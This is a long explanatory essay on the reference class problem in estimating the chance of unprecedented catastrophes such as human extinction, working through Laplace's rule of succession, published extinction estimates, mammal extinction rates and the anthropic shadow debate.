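# The reference class problem for unprecedented global catastrophes

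## What a reference class is, and what happens when there is no precedent

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. To estimate the chance that a driver will crash next year, an insurer takes a set of similar drivers and calculates the share who crashed in a year, which is called the base rate. But any driver belongs to many sets. The same person may be a commuter, a Norwegian and the owner of a red car. Each of these sets has its own crash rate, and nothing about the driver shows which rate is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is mostly a nuisance for car insurers, who have data on millions of crashes, but it is much more serious for catastrophes that have never happened, of which human extinction is the extreme case.

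A short calculation gives an idea of how serious. Suppose someone wants the chance that humans will die out within the next hundred years, and decides to use nothing but the historical record. A common tool for a record with no events in it is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It works on trials, a trial being one occasion on which the event could have happened. Here each year is a trial. After n trials without the event, the rule puts the chance of the event on the next trial at 1/(n+2), so the chance of another clear year is (n+1)/(n+2). If that year does pass without incident, the record is one year longer, and the chance for the year after is (n+2)/(n+3). Multiply m of these fractions together and nearly everything cancels:

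chance of no event in the next m years = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years. With n = 200,000 and m = 100, the chance of surviving the next century is 200,001/200,101, so the chance of extinction is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Someone might object that most of those years are irrelevant because nuclear weapons didn't exist, and start the count in 1945. With n = 81, the chance of survival falls to 82/182, and the chance of extinction rises to about 55%.

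Both calculations use the same formula and the same number of past extinctions (zero). Their answers differ by a factor of about 1,100 only because they start counting from different points.

The 55% estimate is not credible. When the record is short, the rule's result depends mostly on its starting assumption. In 1946, after one year without extinction, it would have put the chance of extinction within a century at 98%. It also gives 55% for any other event that has not occurred since 1945, such as the Moon breaking up. But the 0.05% estimate is not obviously safer, because it assumes that extinction was as likely in a year when a few thousand people hunted with spears as it is in a year when several governments hold nuclear arsenals.

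### John Smith and the narrowest class

The English logician John Venn set out the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, in a passage that *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces from the 1876 edition. Earlier in the book, Venn had taken the class as given. If eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven years more, what follows about John Smith, who is fifty? In this passage he starts with Smith and asks which class to put him in. Smith has tuberculosis, comes from a northern climate, and is a vertebrate. Some of his classes sit inside others, as men sit inside vertebrates. Others only overlap, since many things born in the north are not men. Venn called the choice among them "to a great extent arbitrary", meaning that no logical ground decides it, so some outside consideration must.

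Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies within classes, named the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, whose chance of dying seems to depend on whether he is grouped with men of forty or with people who have tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the obvious answer was to use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics".

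Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, applies the rule to a baseball game. The New York Mets are about to play at home, Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. Figures exist for home games and for home games that Gooden pitches, but not for games with Hernandez. So the rule selects Gooden's home games, the narrowest class with a usable record. The rule's requirement of reliable statistics stops the narrowing. Without it, one could add details until the class held only this one game, and the "frequency" of wins would be the game's still unknown result.

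The rule has two weak points, both emphasized by the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning has some version of the reference class problem. One is that there may be no single narrowest class, as an earlier example from Venn shows. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine out of ten consumptives benefit from living there. Both statements can be true. A doctor must decide whether to send John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, to Madeira. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. If nobody has kept figures on consumptive Englishmen in particular, the rule supports equally strong recommendations to go and to stay at home. Venn thought the doctor could not decide without more data.

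The other weak point in Reichenbach's rule is the word "reliable", because reliability is a matter of degree. Statistics on forty consumptive Englishmen would match John Smith's case more closely than statistics on forty thousand consumptives, but they would be much less reliable. The rule doesn't specify how to weigh a closer match against a larger sample.

Later writers tried to supply one. Henry Kyburg, whose system Loui programmed, gave each class a range instead of a single frequency. If the narrow class's range contains the broad class's whole range, Kyburg uses the broad class. If two classes disagree and neither sits inside the other, he uses neither and looks for a third, which will usually support only a weaker conclusion. For John Smith, that conclusion is justified but gives his doctor little help. The legal scholar Edward Cheng, in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class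 Problem*, proposed borrowing the methods that statisticians use to choose between models. Roughly, these methods favour a finer division of the cases only if it improves the fit to the recorded outcomes enough to justify the added complexity.

For extinction, the years since 1945 are a narrower class than the full 200,000, so they would be the class to use if 81 years without an extinction counted as reliable statistics. It is hard to see how they could, because even if the true risk had been as high as 1% a year, the chance of 81 clear years in a row would still have been 44%. Model selection would choose the 200,000 years, because a record with no extinctions fits every division of the past equally well, and the penalty for complexity then favors the broadest class. But it would make the same choice whether or not the risk changed in 1945, since only an extinction could have shown the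 difference.

### When the event has never happened

John Smith's doctor can count deaths in every reference class he tries. Someone estimating the risk of extinction lacks that advantage in two separate ways.

There are no earlier human extinctions to count, so people use a reference class of events that seem related. The literature offers at least six: the survival of species, mass-death events such as wars and plagues, nuclear near misses, technologies that people once feared, failed predictions of doom, and species displaced by more capable ones. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* that nobody can measure how a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear near miss relates to human extinction, because human extinction has never occurred. The link is a matter of judgement, even when the count of related events is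 exact.

The record also contains no cases of the event itself. An estimator can count the years or the crises in it, but the number of human extinctions is always zero. That zero was partly guaranteed, because only living people can consult a record, so nobody could have read one that included human extinction, however high the risk had been. Writers on the subject call this an observation selection effect.

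Before calculating a probability, the estimator must decide which cases belong to the class, what outcome counts, and what a single trial is. Each choice can change the answer substantially, as published work on more familiar risks shows.

A probability estimate for a catastrophe means little without the specific outcome it refers to. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, which Rowe and Beard summarise, gave two figures for a global pandemic in the next hundred years. It gave 5% for a pandemic bad enough that it *could* set off a chain of events leading to permanent collapse, and 0.0001% for one that actually ended in permanent collapse or the death of everyone. The same people made both estimates, for the same hazard over the same century, yet the first is 50,000 times the second.

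The choice of class and the choice of trial both caused problems in a dispute over laboratory work on dangerous strains of influenza, which Rowe and Beard also describe. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated how often workers in high-security laboratories infect themselves. They first took a year of one laboratory's operation as the trial and found four infections in just under 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% a year. A different set of laboratories had recorded hours worked, with three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% a year for each full-time worker. The rate per laboratory was therefore a fifth of the rate per worker, though one would expect it to be higher, since a laboratory may well employ several people. The resulting estimates of the chance of starting a pandemic were 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year and 0.05–0.6% per worker-year.

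The virologist Ron Fouchier replied in 2015 that the historical laboratories were the wrong class, because the ones doing this research took extra precautions. This roughly follows Reichenbach's advice to use a narrower class, but Fouchier had no infection statistics for that class. He granted that nobody knew how much safer some of the precautions made the work, assumed a factor of at least ten, made further adjustments of the same kind, and concluded that an infection which then spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found that the two sides' estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both had used the same simple model of the same risk and laboratory infections, unlike human extinction, have happened before.

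### Getting a number out of zero events

If an event has happened zero times in n trials, its observed frequency is zero, but using zero as its base rate would make every first occurrence impossible. There are three common ways to avoid this.

The rule of succession starts from a prior, meaning the spread of probabilities that a person holds before looking at the record. Laplace's prior treats every possible yearly chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. This is a strange prior for extinction, because it implies that, before counting any years, humans had an even chance of dying out in the first one. Laplace famously used the rule to find the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the formula implies.

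The Jeffreys prior, written Beta(0.5, 0.5), is an alternative starting point that puts more weight on the event being almost impossible or almost certain. After n trials without the event, it gives a probability of 1/(2n+2) that the event will happen in the next one, about half of Laplace's answer. With plenty of events in the record, the choice between these priors would hardly matter, because the data would soon outweigh the prior. Beard and colleagues note that data on extinction are so thin that the prior matters far more than it does in ordinary science.

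The remaining method avoids a prior, but it only estimates how high the yearly risk could be before a record without catastrophes became surprising. If the risk is r a year, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1−r)^n. Ruling out any r that makes this chance smaller than a chosen cut-off, say 5%, leaves an upper bound of roughly 3/n a year. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall published a bound of this general kind in 2019, based on how long humans have survived. Such a bound doesn't show how far below it the true risk lies.

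Here is what each method gives for extinction within a century, on the two records from the worked example.

| Method | 200,000 clear years | 81 clear years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 0.05% | 55% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.025% | 33% |
| Upper bound (5% cut-off) | 0.15% | 97.5% |

The choice of prior for extinction affects the result, but the choice of reference class affects it far more. Changing the prior (reading down a column) moves the answer by a factor of three to six, and some of that is only the difference between an estimate and an upper bound. Changing the class (reading across a row) moves it by a factor of 650 to 1,300.

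Splitting time more finely hardly changes the estimate. The short record gives 53% with decades as trials and 55% with days. The choice of trial becomes important when each trial is a crisis, a species or an invention instead of a unit of time, because the estimator then also has to say how many of them the next century will contain.

Most of these methods produce a yearly rate, but most published claims are about a century, so the rate has to be converted. If the risk is r every year, the chance of at least one event in a hundred years is 1 − (1−r)^100. BioEdge, for instance, reports an estimate of 0.1% a year and converts it to 9.5% for the century. Multiplying by a hundred gives 10%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails at higher rates. The rule of succession gives about 1.2% for the year after 81 years without an event, and multiplying that by a hundred gives an impossible 120%.

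Compounding the 1.2% annual risk over the century gives 70%, while the rule gave 55%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ in whether the annual risk is taken as known and constant. Under the rule it is unknown, so each further year without the event lowers the estimate for the next. Two people can therefore agree on the record and on the chance for next year, yet differ by 15 percentage points on the century.

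### Headline figures

Most readers see none of this arithmetic, only a headline figure, which is a single published number for the total chance of existential catastrophe over a stated period. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Three headline figures are often cited, and they do not all refer to the same event.

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, made the oldest of these estimates. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, says he started with a risk of about 5% that humans would be extinct within five centuries, a "guesstimate" he formed by considering nuclear war, engineered disease, pollution and a long list of more unusual dangers. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which holds that a person alive today is unlikely to be among the very first of all the humans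 who will ever live, so a very long human future is less likely than it seems. (Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, discusses a different "reference class" problem within the doomsday argument, which is about which group of observers a person should count as a random member of, not which past events to use as a record.) Leslie's book came out the following month with a different number. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) quotes it as putting the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies the 30% risk that later writers repeat. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, gave no number and wrote only that humans "may well have a good chance" of lasting five centuries.

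In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50-50 chance of surviving to the end of the present century. His estimate concerns the loss of civilisation, which humans might survive. This is easy to confuse with human extinction, and even Beard and colleagues list Rees among people who estimated the probability of extinction.

The best known estimate today comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at a "(very rough)" one in six. This covers extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Ord based the estimate on his own judgement of the various hazards rather than a count of past cases.

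| Source of the figure | Figure | Event | Period | As a constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, article | 40% | extinction | 500 years | 0.10% |
| Leslie's book | 30% | extinction | 500 years | 0.07% |
| Rees | 50% | loss of civilisation | to 2100 | 0.7% |
| Ord | 1 in 6 | existential catastrophe | 100 years | 0.18% |

The last column changes the order of the estimates. Leslie's 30% is nearly twice Ord's one in six, but it covers five centuries, so it comes to about 7% per century, less than half of Ord's figure.

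None of the three came from choosing a reference class and counting. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, who reviewed Leslie's book for Times Higher Education, complained that Leslie discussed the dangers one at a time, with much talk of probability, but then declined to combine them. Actuaries have standard methods for adding up several risks of death. Leslie instead reported what he "feels inclined to say".

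A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked against a record of outcomes. If a forecaster often announces a 1 in 6 chance of rain, it should rain on about one in six of those days. Nobody can check a probability of extinction this way, because there will be no such record. One could test forecasters on nearer and smaller events instead, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how skill at short-range questions relates to skill at long-range ones. They also report that even the best performers in a large forecasting project, known as superforecasters, did markedly worse on questions that looked more than twelve months ahead.

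Some of the figures in circulation were never meant as predictions. Rowe and Beard distinguish between using a probability to predict a catastrophe, to rank priorities, and to get people to agree on a working number. Their example is the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, which includes a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. Stern needed the number, which is unrelated to climate, to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. As Rowe and Beard read it, he picked a value that his audience would not think too low. The number has since appeared in lists of extinction estimates next to figures intended as forecasts.

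The fullest survey of such estimates, by Beard, Rowe and Fox, collected 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, covering 13 kinds of hazard. Of their 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on artificial intelligence was in that group. The survey cites Rees and Stern as examples of individual opinion given without clear reasoning. Opinion still has some value as evidence, and they recommend gathering more of it, provided that someone elicits it from groups of experts in a structured way, over several rounds and with reasons attached. Hardly anyone had done this for extinction. Few of the individuals who gave a number had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty, or even stated it. Beard, Rowe and Fox attribute this largely to reputation, because an expert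 who admits to a wide range looks less credible than one who gives a single figure.

Beard and colleagues also graded each method from Very Low to High. Individual opinion scored Low to Medium for rigour and Very Low for handling uncertainty. Extrapolation from historical data, which includes the use of reference classes, scored Low on both. Beard and colleagues describe these grades as informal, and it would be a mistake to rely on them. Two years earlier, a working paper by Rowe and Beard had rated extrapolation from existing data High for rigour and individual opinion High for handling uncertainty. The later extrapolation category is a little broader because it includes simple models, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. Within two years, people who had read most of the literature on the question changed their minds about whether counting past cases is a rigorous way to estimate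 the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

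## How long humans and other mammal species survive

Species survival has the longest record of the six reference classes. Humans have lived with asteroids, eruptions and new diseases for at least 200,000 years, and palaeontologists have dated the first and last fossils of thousands of other mammal species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used both records to set an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Adding up separate estimates for each natural hazard may leave out hazards that nobody has thought of. Survival records cover those hazards too, because they could also have caused extinctions.

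### The bound from human survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set an upper bound by ruling out any yearly rate that would make such a long record too unlikely. They assume a constant rate μ, so the chance that a species survives for at least t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the species' total lifetime.

For a cut-off likelihood L, the highest rate allowed is μ = ln(1/L)/t. With L = 0.1 and t = 200,000, that is 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. With L set at one in a million it is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. (Strictly, L is a relative likelihood, measured against that of a rate of 1 in 100 million a year. A species with such a low rate would almost certainly survive 200,000 years, so the comparison makes no visible difference.)

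The 10% for the first bound is the probability of the record if the true rate were 1 in 87,000. It is not the probability that the true rate is higher than that, which also depends on a prior. Someone who began with even odds between 1 in 87,000 and a negligible rate should now favour the negligible rate by 10 to 1. Someone who began by favouring 1 in 14,000 over a negligible rate by a million to one would now be at even odds. Few people hold a prior like that, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the 1 in 14,000 bound as almost guaranteed and the 1 in 87,000 bound as only likely.

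The bound also depends on when humans began. The 200,000-year figure is based on anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia. Fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though their braincases may be more primitive. One could also count from the split from the Neanderthals or from the origin of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the record | Years | Yearly bound, L = 0.1 | Per century | Yearly bound, L = one in a million | Per century |
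|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.69% |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.073% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.44% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.039% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.23% |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.012% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.069% |

The last row is the most doubtful, although it looks the most reassuring. The genus *Homo* has survived for two million years, but every species in it except *Homo sapiens* has died out. A lineage can lose many branches and still have living descendants, so two million years of unbroken descent is weaker evidence about the risk to a single species than the formula implies. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that, in fossil studies generally, extinction rates calculated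 for genera are bound to underestimate the rates for species.

### Whether the risk stays constant as a species ages

The assumption of a constant extinction rate comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed in 1973 that a group's chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* describes his method. Ecologists plot the share of a population still alive at each age on a logarithmic scale. The plot is a straight line if the risk of death stays the same with age, and it gets steeper if the risk rises. Van Valen drew these plots for fossil lineages instead of individual animals and inferred that their risk of extinction was constant.

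In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that mammal species typically last about a million years, and compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old who will live to eighty. The comparison suggests that humans have about 800,000 years left. But Michael Aird points out in *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years* that if the risk of extinction is roughly constant, a species that has already lasted 200,000 years has the same expected time left as a new one, which is another million years.

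Marine fossils do not quite fit Van Valen's law, because old genera survive extinction events more often than young ones do. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) tested whether old genera had become tougher over time in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*. In their model, each genus gets a fixed toughness when it first appears, and each extinction event removes the genera whose toughness is lowest once luck is added. The model's only adjustable parameter was the strength of luck, and its survival rates correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. Letting toughness grow with age barely improved the fit, so old genera do better because the fragile ones have already died out.

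If mammal species also differ in toughness, the average extinction rate for all mammals will be somewhat too low for a young species such as humans, because the tough species live longest and so contribute most of the years in the average. But marine animals are very different from primates, so a study of marine genera is not a sound basis for a correction factor for humans.

### Other mammals and other hominins

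Human survival so far only sets an upper bound on our extinction rate. Estimating the rate itself requires a reference class in which extinctions have happened, and mammals are the obvious choice. Biologists measure the rate in extinctions per million species-years. A million species-years could be a thousand species observed for a thousand years each. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the mammal record to test their upper bound, because if similar species died out much faster than the bound allows, something would be wrong with it.

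The published rates range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, a factor of nearly 80. They correspond to a 0.00023% to 0.018% chance of extinction per century, well below the upper limit of 0.12% from the 200,000-year record.

The high figure comes from a 2011 fossil study by Anthony Barnosky's team, which Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues describe in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses* (2015). The team charted when thousands of mammal species appeared and disappeared in the rocks, then calculated extinction rates over intervals ranging from single years to millions of years. Earlier estimates of 0.1 to 1 had relied mainly on marine invertebrates, whose species probably last longer than those of vertebrates. Ceballos and colleagues wanted to show that modern extinctions far exceed the natural rate, so they deliberately chose a high natural rate and rounded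 1.8 up to 2.

The low figure comes from molecular trees, which biologists build by comparing the DNA of living species to estimate when their ancestors diverged. These trees omit extinct species, so biologists have to infer the extinction rate from the pattern of the surviving branches. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* that researchers disagree about whether this pattern can be used to separate extinction from the birth of new species. They selected their data to meet the known objections, found median rates of 0.023 to 0.135 for land plants and animals, and settled on a typical rate of about 0.1.

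One reason to doubt the lowest figure for mammals is that it implies an average species lifetime of 43 million years, while Ord gives a typical lifetime of about one million. The high figure implies 560,000 years, which is much closer to Ord's estimate.

The difference between fossil and DNA evidence does not fully explain the gap. Andermann and colleagues used last fossil dates for 351 extinct mammal species to estimate a global rate of only 0.039 extinctions per million species-years for 126,000 years ago, before the first increase they link to the spread of humans. At that rate, the 6,065 mammal species then alive would have lost about one species every 4,200 years. For North American mammals over the past 66 million years, they cite an earlier estimate of 0.249.

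The estimate also depends on which mammals are used. In the same study, the rate 126,000 years ago was 0.018 for rodents, 0.12 for primates, and 4.2 for the order of horses, rhinos and tapirs, more than 200 times the rate for rodents. The last figure probably overstates the natural rate, because the analysis found no change in it up to the present, so it includes losses from the period when humans were hunting. Primates are the narrower class for humans, which Reichenbach would have recommended using, and their rate gives about 0.0012% per century. Molecular studies of primates give roughly two to three times as much.

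Hominins, the group containing humans and their extinct relatives, are a still narrower reference class. Their median fossil lifespan is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate μ is constant, the median lifetime is (ln 2)/μ, so these figures correspond to extinction rates of about 0.011% and 0.007% per century. Hominins therefore seem to have died out faster than typical mammals. *Homo erectus* was an exception, lasting more than 1.7 million years. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years.

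Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that all these rates are consistent with their bound. This is true of their 200,000-year bound, but the highest mammal rate, 1 in 560,000 a year, exceeds the bound of 1 in 870,000 they derive from the genus *Homo*. The conflict is mild, because a single lineage facing the higher rate would still have a 2.7% chance of lasting two million years, and a branching one would have a better chance.

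It is unclear whether any of these animals resemble humans closely enough for a useful comparison. Humans live on every continent, number in the billions and eat almost anything, all of which protect a species from extinction. But they are also large and slow to reproduce, traits that are sometimes associated with a higher risk of extinction. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to competition between hominin species, a pressure that humans no longer face because they are the only hominins left. On balance, the natural risk to humans today is probably lower than the class average, but no record shows how much lower because no other mammal has lived as humans do.

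### Eruptions, asteroids and mass extinctions

Another way to test the bound is to look at how often large natural disasters happen. If an asteroid that would certainly kill everyone struck every 10,000 years, the true extinction rate would have to be at least 1 in 10,000 a year, and the bound would be wrong. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates for several kinds of disaster:

| Event | Average interval |
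|---|---|
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 to 1.1 million years |
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million years |
| Flood basalt (lava covering a vast region) | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Only the eruptions are frequent enough to approach or exceed these bounds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that a rate of one eruption every 17,000 years exceeds their most conservative bound, but this seems to be a slip, since 1 in 17,000 is a little lower than 1 in 14,000. It does exceed the 1 in 87,000 bound.

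Even so, an eruption of that size would not necessarily cause human extinction. At the higher frequency, humans would have lived through about a dozen of them. The largest of the past two million years was Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers believe it nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. The flood basalts that geologists connect with mass extinctions are far rarer than eruptions of this size. The most destructive asteroid impacts are also rare. A 1 km asteroid would probably not cause a global catastrophe, and an impact that put enough dust in the air to disrupt photosynthesis would happen about once in 15 million years.

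Mass extinctions are also far too rare to conflict with the bound. There have been 18 in the past 541 million years, five of them major. That is one every 30 million years, or 0.00033% per century, and this rate overstates the risk to any given species because some species survive each mass extinction.

### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect may bias all of these records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this effect makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are. The title refers to the part of Earth's possible history that no one could observe because it would have left no observers.

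Their example can be illustrated with a hundred imaginary Earths, each with an even chance of one Toba-sized eruption in a million years. Humans survive such an eruption only one time in ten. Fifty Earths have no eruption, and humans survive on five of the fifty that do. People therefore exist on 55 Earths, and only 5 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, so the inhabitants would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody ever survived an eruption, no inhabited Earth would have one on record, however frequent eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history of how likely an event is if it would certainly kill everyone.

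They expect this bias for hazards, such as eruptions and asteroid impacts, that could have ended the human line, are poorly understood, and are known mainly from traces on Earth. The bias is weaker for exploding stars because astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies. They also criticise Piet Hut and Martin Rees's well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived more violent collisions with cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years. If those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to make the argument.

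Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the objection seriously because their bound relies on this kind of record. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, anyone able to date fossils would find a long human past, even if the risk of extinction had been high and their ancestors had been lucky.

### Four models of the delay

To measure the possible distortion, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second random quantity, the time S that a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. They then recalculated the likelihood of a 200,000-year record, counting only species that reach this stage before dying out. They tried four assumptions about S:

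- The change happens in one step, equally likely in any year, such as a chance mutation that made language possible.
- It happens in one step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps as the population grows.
- It requires several steps in sequence.
- It takes a fixed number of years, with no element of chance.

Under the one-step model with a constant chance, the distortion has a ceiling. If the step takes 20,000 years on average, the bound of 6.9 in 100,000 a year rises only to 7.3 in 100,000. As the step becomes ever slower, the likelihood approaches

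(1 + μt)e^(−μt)

in place of e^(−μt). Setting this equal to 0.1 moves the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 a year. Setting it to one in a million moves the other bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Neither changes by as much as a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years.

This is because species that survive by this kind of luck usually have a short past. Suppose a species would normally need a million years to develop science and faces extinction about once every thousand years. Nearly all such species go extinct before developing science. The few that succeed do so very early, after about a thousand years on average, so their scientists would find a past of about that length. Human scientists find a past of at least 200,000 years. If the chance of developing science rises over time, or if science requires two steps in sequence, the typical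 past in this example is still only about 2,000 years.

The fixed-time model is the exception because it rules out early success. If science takes exactly τ years, every species that develops it has already survived at least τ years, so only the years after τ count as evidence and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)). With τ at 195,000 years, humans would have only 5,000 years of evidence, and the bound at L = 0.1 would loosen to about 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% per century. With τ at 200,000 years, there would be no bound. The models with a rising chance or several steps approach the same result if the rise is steep enough or there are enough steps.

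Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model as implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), roughly 1 in 500 million (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). Preferring the fixed-time model would require believing that science was even less likely to develop early than humans were to survive that long. They also cite archaeological evidence that modern behaviour, such as making art and ornaments, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while traces of art and advanced tools in Africa go back 164,000 years. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing can't have been fixed.

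That evidence is suggestive, but it concerns ornaments and blades. Nobody was dating fossils 100,000 years ago, and archaeology provides little evidence of how early people could have started.

### Objections to the shadow itself

More recent critics think that no correction was needed in the first place. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the models above ask the wrong question. They take it as given that humans became capable of science, and then ask how surprising a 200,000-year past is. But becoming capable of science is itself evidence, because a species facing a high extinction rate would rarely have got that far. The complete evidence is that humans have survived for t years and developed science within that time. Its likelihood is

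F(t) × e^(−μt)

where F(t) is the chance that a surviving species develops science within t years. F(t) doesn't contain μ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every extinction rate by the same amount and drops out of the comparison. The original bounds return unchanged, even in the fixed-time model.

Thomas makes the point by imagining Jill, a Martian whose species faces no risk of extinction and who studies the history of Earth. She could have found that humans had died out, but she finds that they have lasted 200,000 years. Surely she should count this as evidence that their extinction rate is low. Jack, a human, knows the same facts. The only difference is that Jack knows he is Jack, and it is hard to see how he could learn anything about extinction rates from that.

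The same reasoning answers the example of the hundred Earths. For someone who already knew that the chance of an eruption was 50%, it would be right to expect few eruptions in the history of an inhabited planet. The scientists' problem runs the other way, since they know the history and want the chance. Suppose they find k eruptions in n periods, all survived. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the chance of surviving one, the likelihood of their record is proportional to

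P^k × (1−P)^(n−k) × Q^k

When Q is known, the last factor does not depend on P, so the best estimate of P is k/n, the ordinary frequency. Ćirković and colleagues give essentially this formula when they extend their example to several disasters.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford had already reached much the same conclusion, though he called himself extremely uncertain. He imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000. If surviving the first round were no evidence of which gun the player had picked, there would be no reason to prefer either gun for the second.

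Crisford found one way the anthropic shadow argument could still work, which requires that the universe contain very many inhabited planets and that people reason as though they were randomly chosen from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. Nobody has explained what "the same point" would mean for an alien species. One reader defended the argument in the comments but later withdrew the defence.

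Thomas assumes that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be, and he expects some philosophers to disagree. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still accepts the shadow and thinks it could shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which in his view leaves millions of years. Thomas seems to have the better argument, because the alternative requires ignoring evidence that an outsider would clearly use. For the human record, accepting the correction makes little difference outside the fixed-time model and its close relatives, raising the century figure at L = 0.1 only from 0.12% to 0.19%.

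### Why the bound excludes modern weapons

A much more serious limit, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state, is that the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Better technology and a larger population may have reduced the danger from eruptions or famine, but an upper bound stays valid if the risk falls. Early humans lived without nuclear weapons, so their 200,000 years of survival are no evidence about the risk from those weapons.

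If the yearly risk has varied, the same calculation gives a bound on its average over the whole period, and recent changes barely affect an average over 200,000 years. Suppose the risk was zero until 1945 and has been 1% a year since. The average over 200,000 years is then about 1 in 250,000 a year, well below both bounds. A risk hundreds of times greater than 1 in 87,000 a year could therefore have appeared in 1945, and human survival to date would still be unsurprising.

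The bound is more useful for natural risks that modern life has made worse. A disease that would once have died out with an isolated group can now travel by plane, and a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. To reconcile that with the record, they would have to explain how modern conditions multiplied the risk at least 14-fold under the loosest bound, or 870-fold under the tightest.

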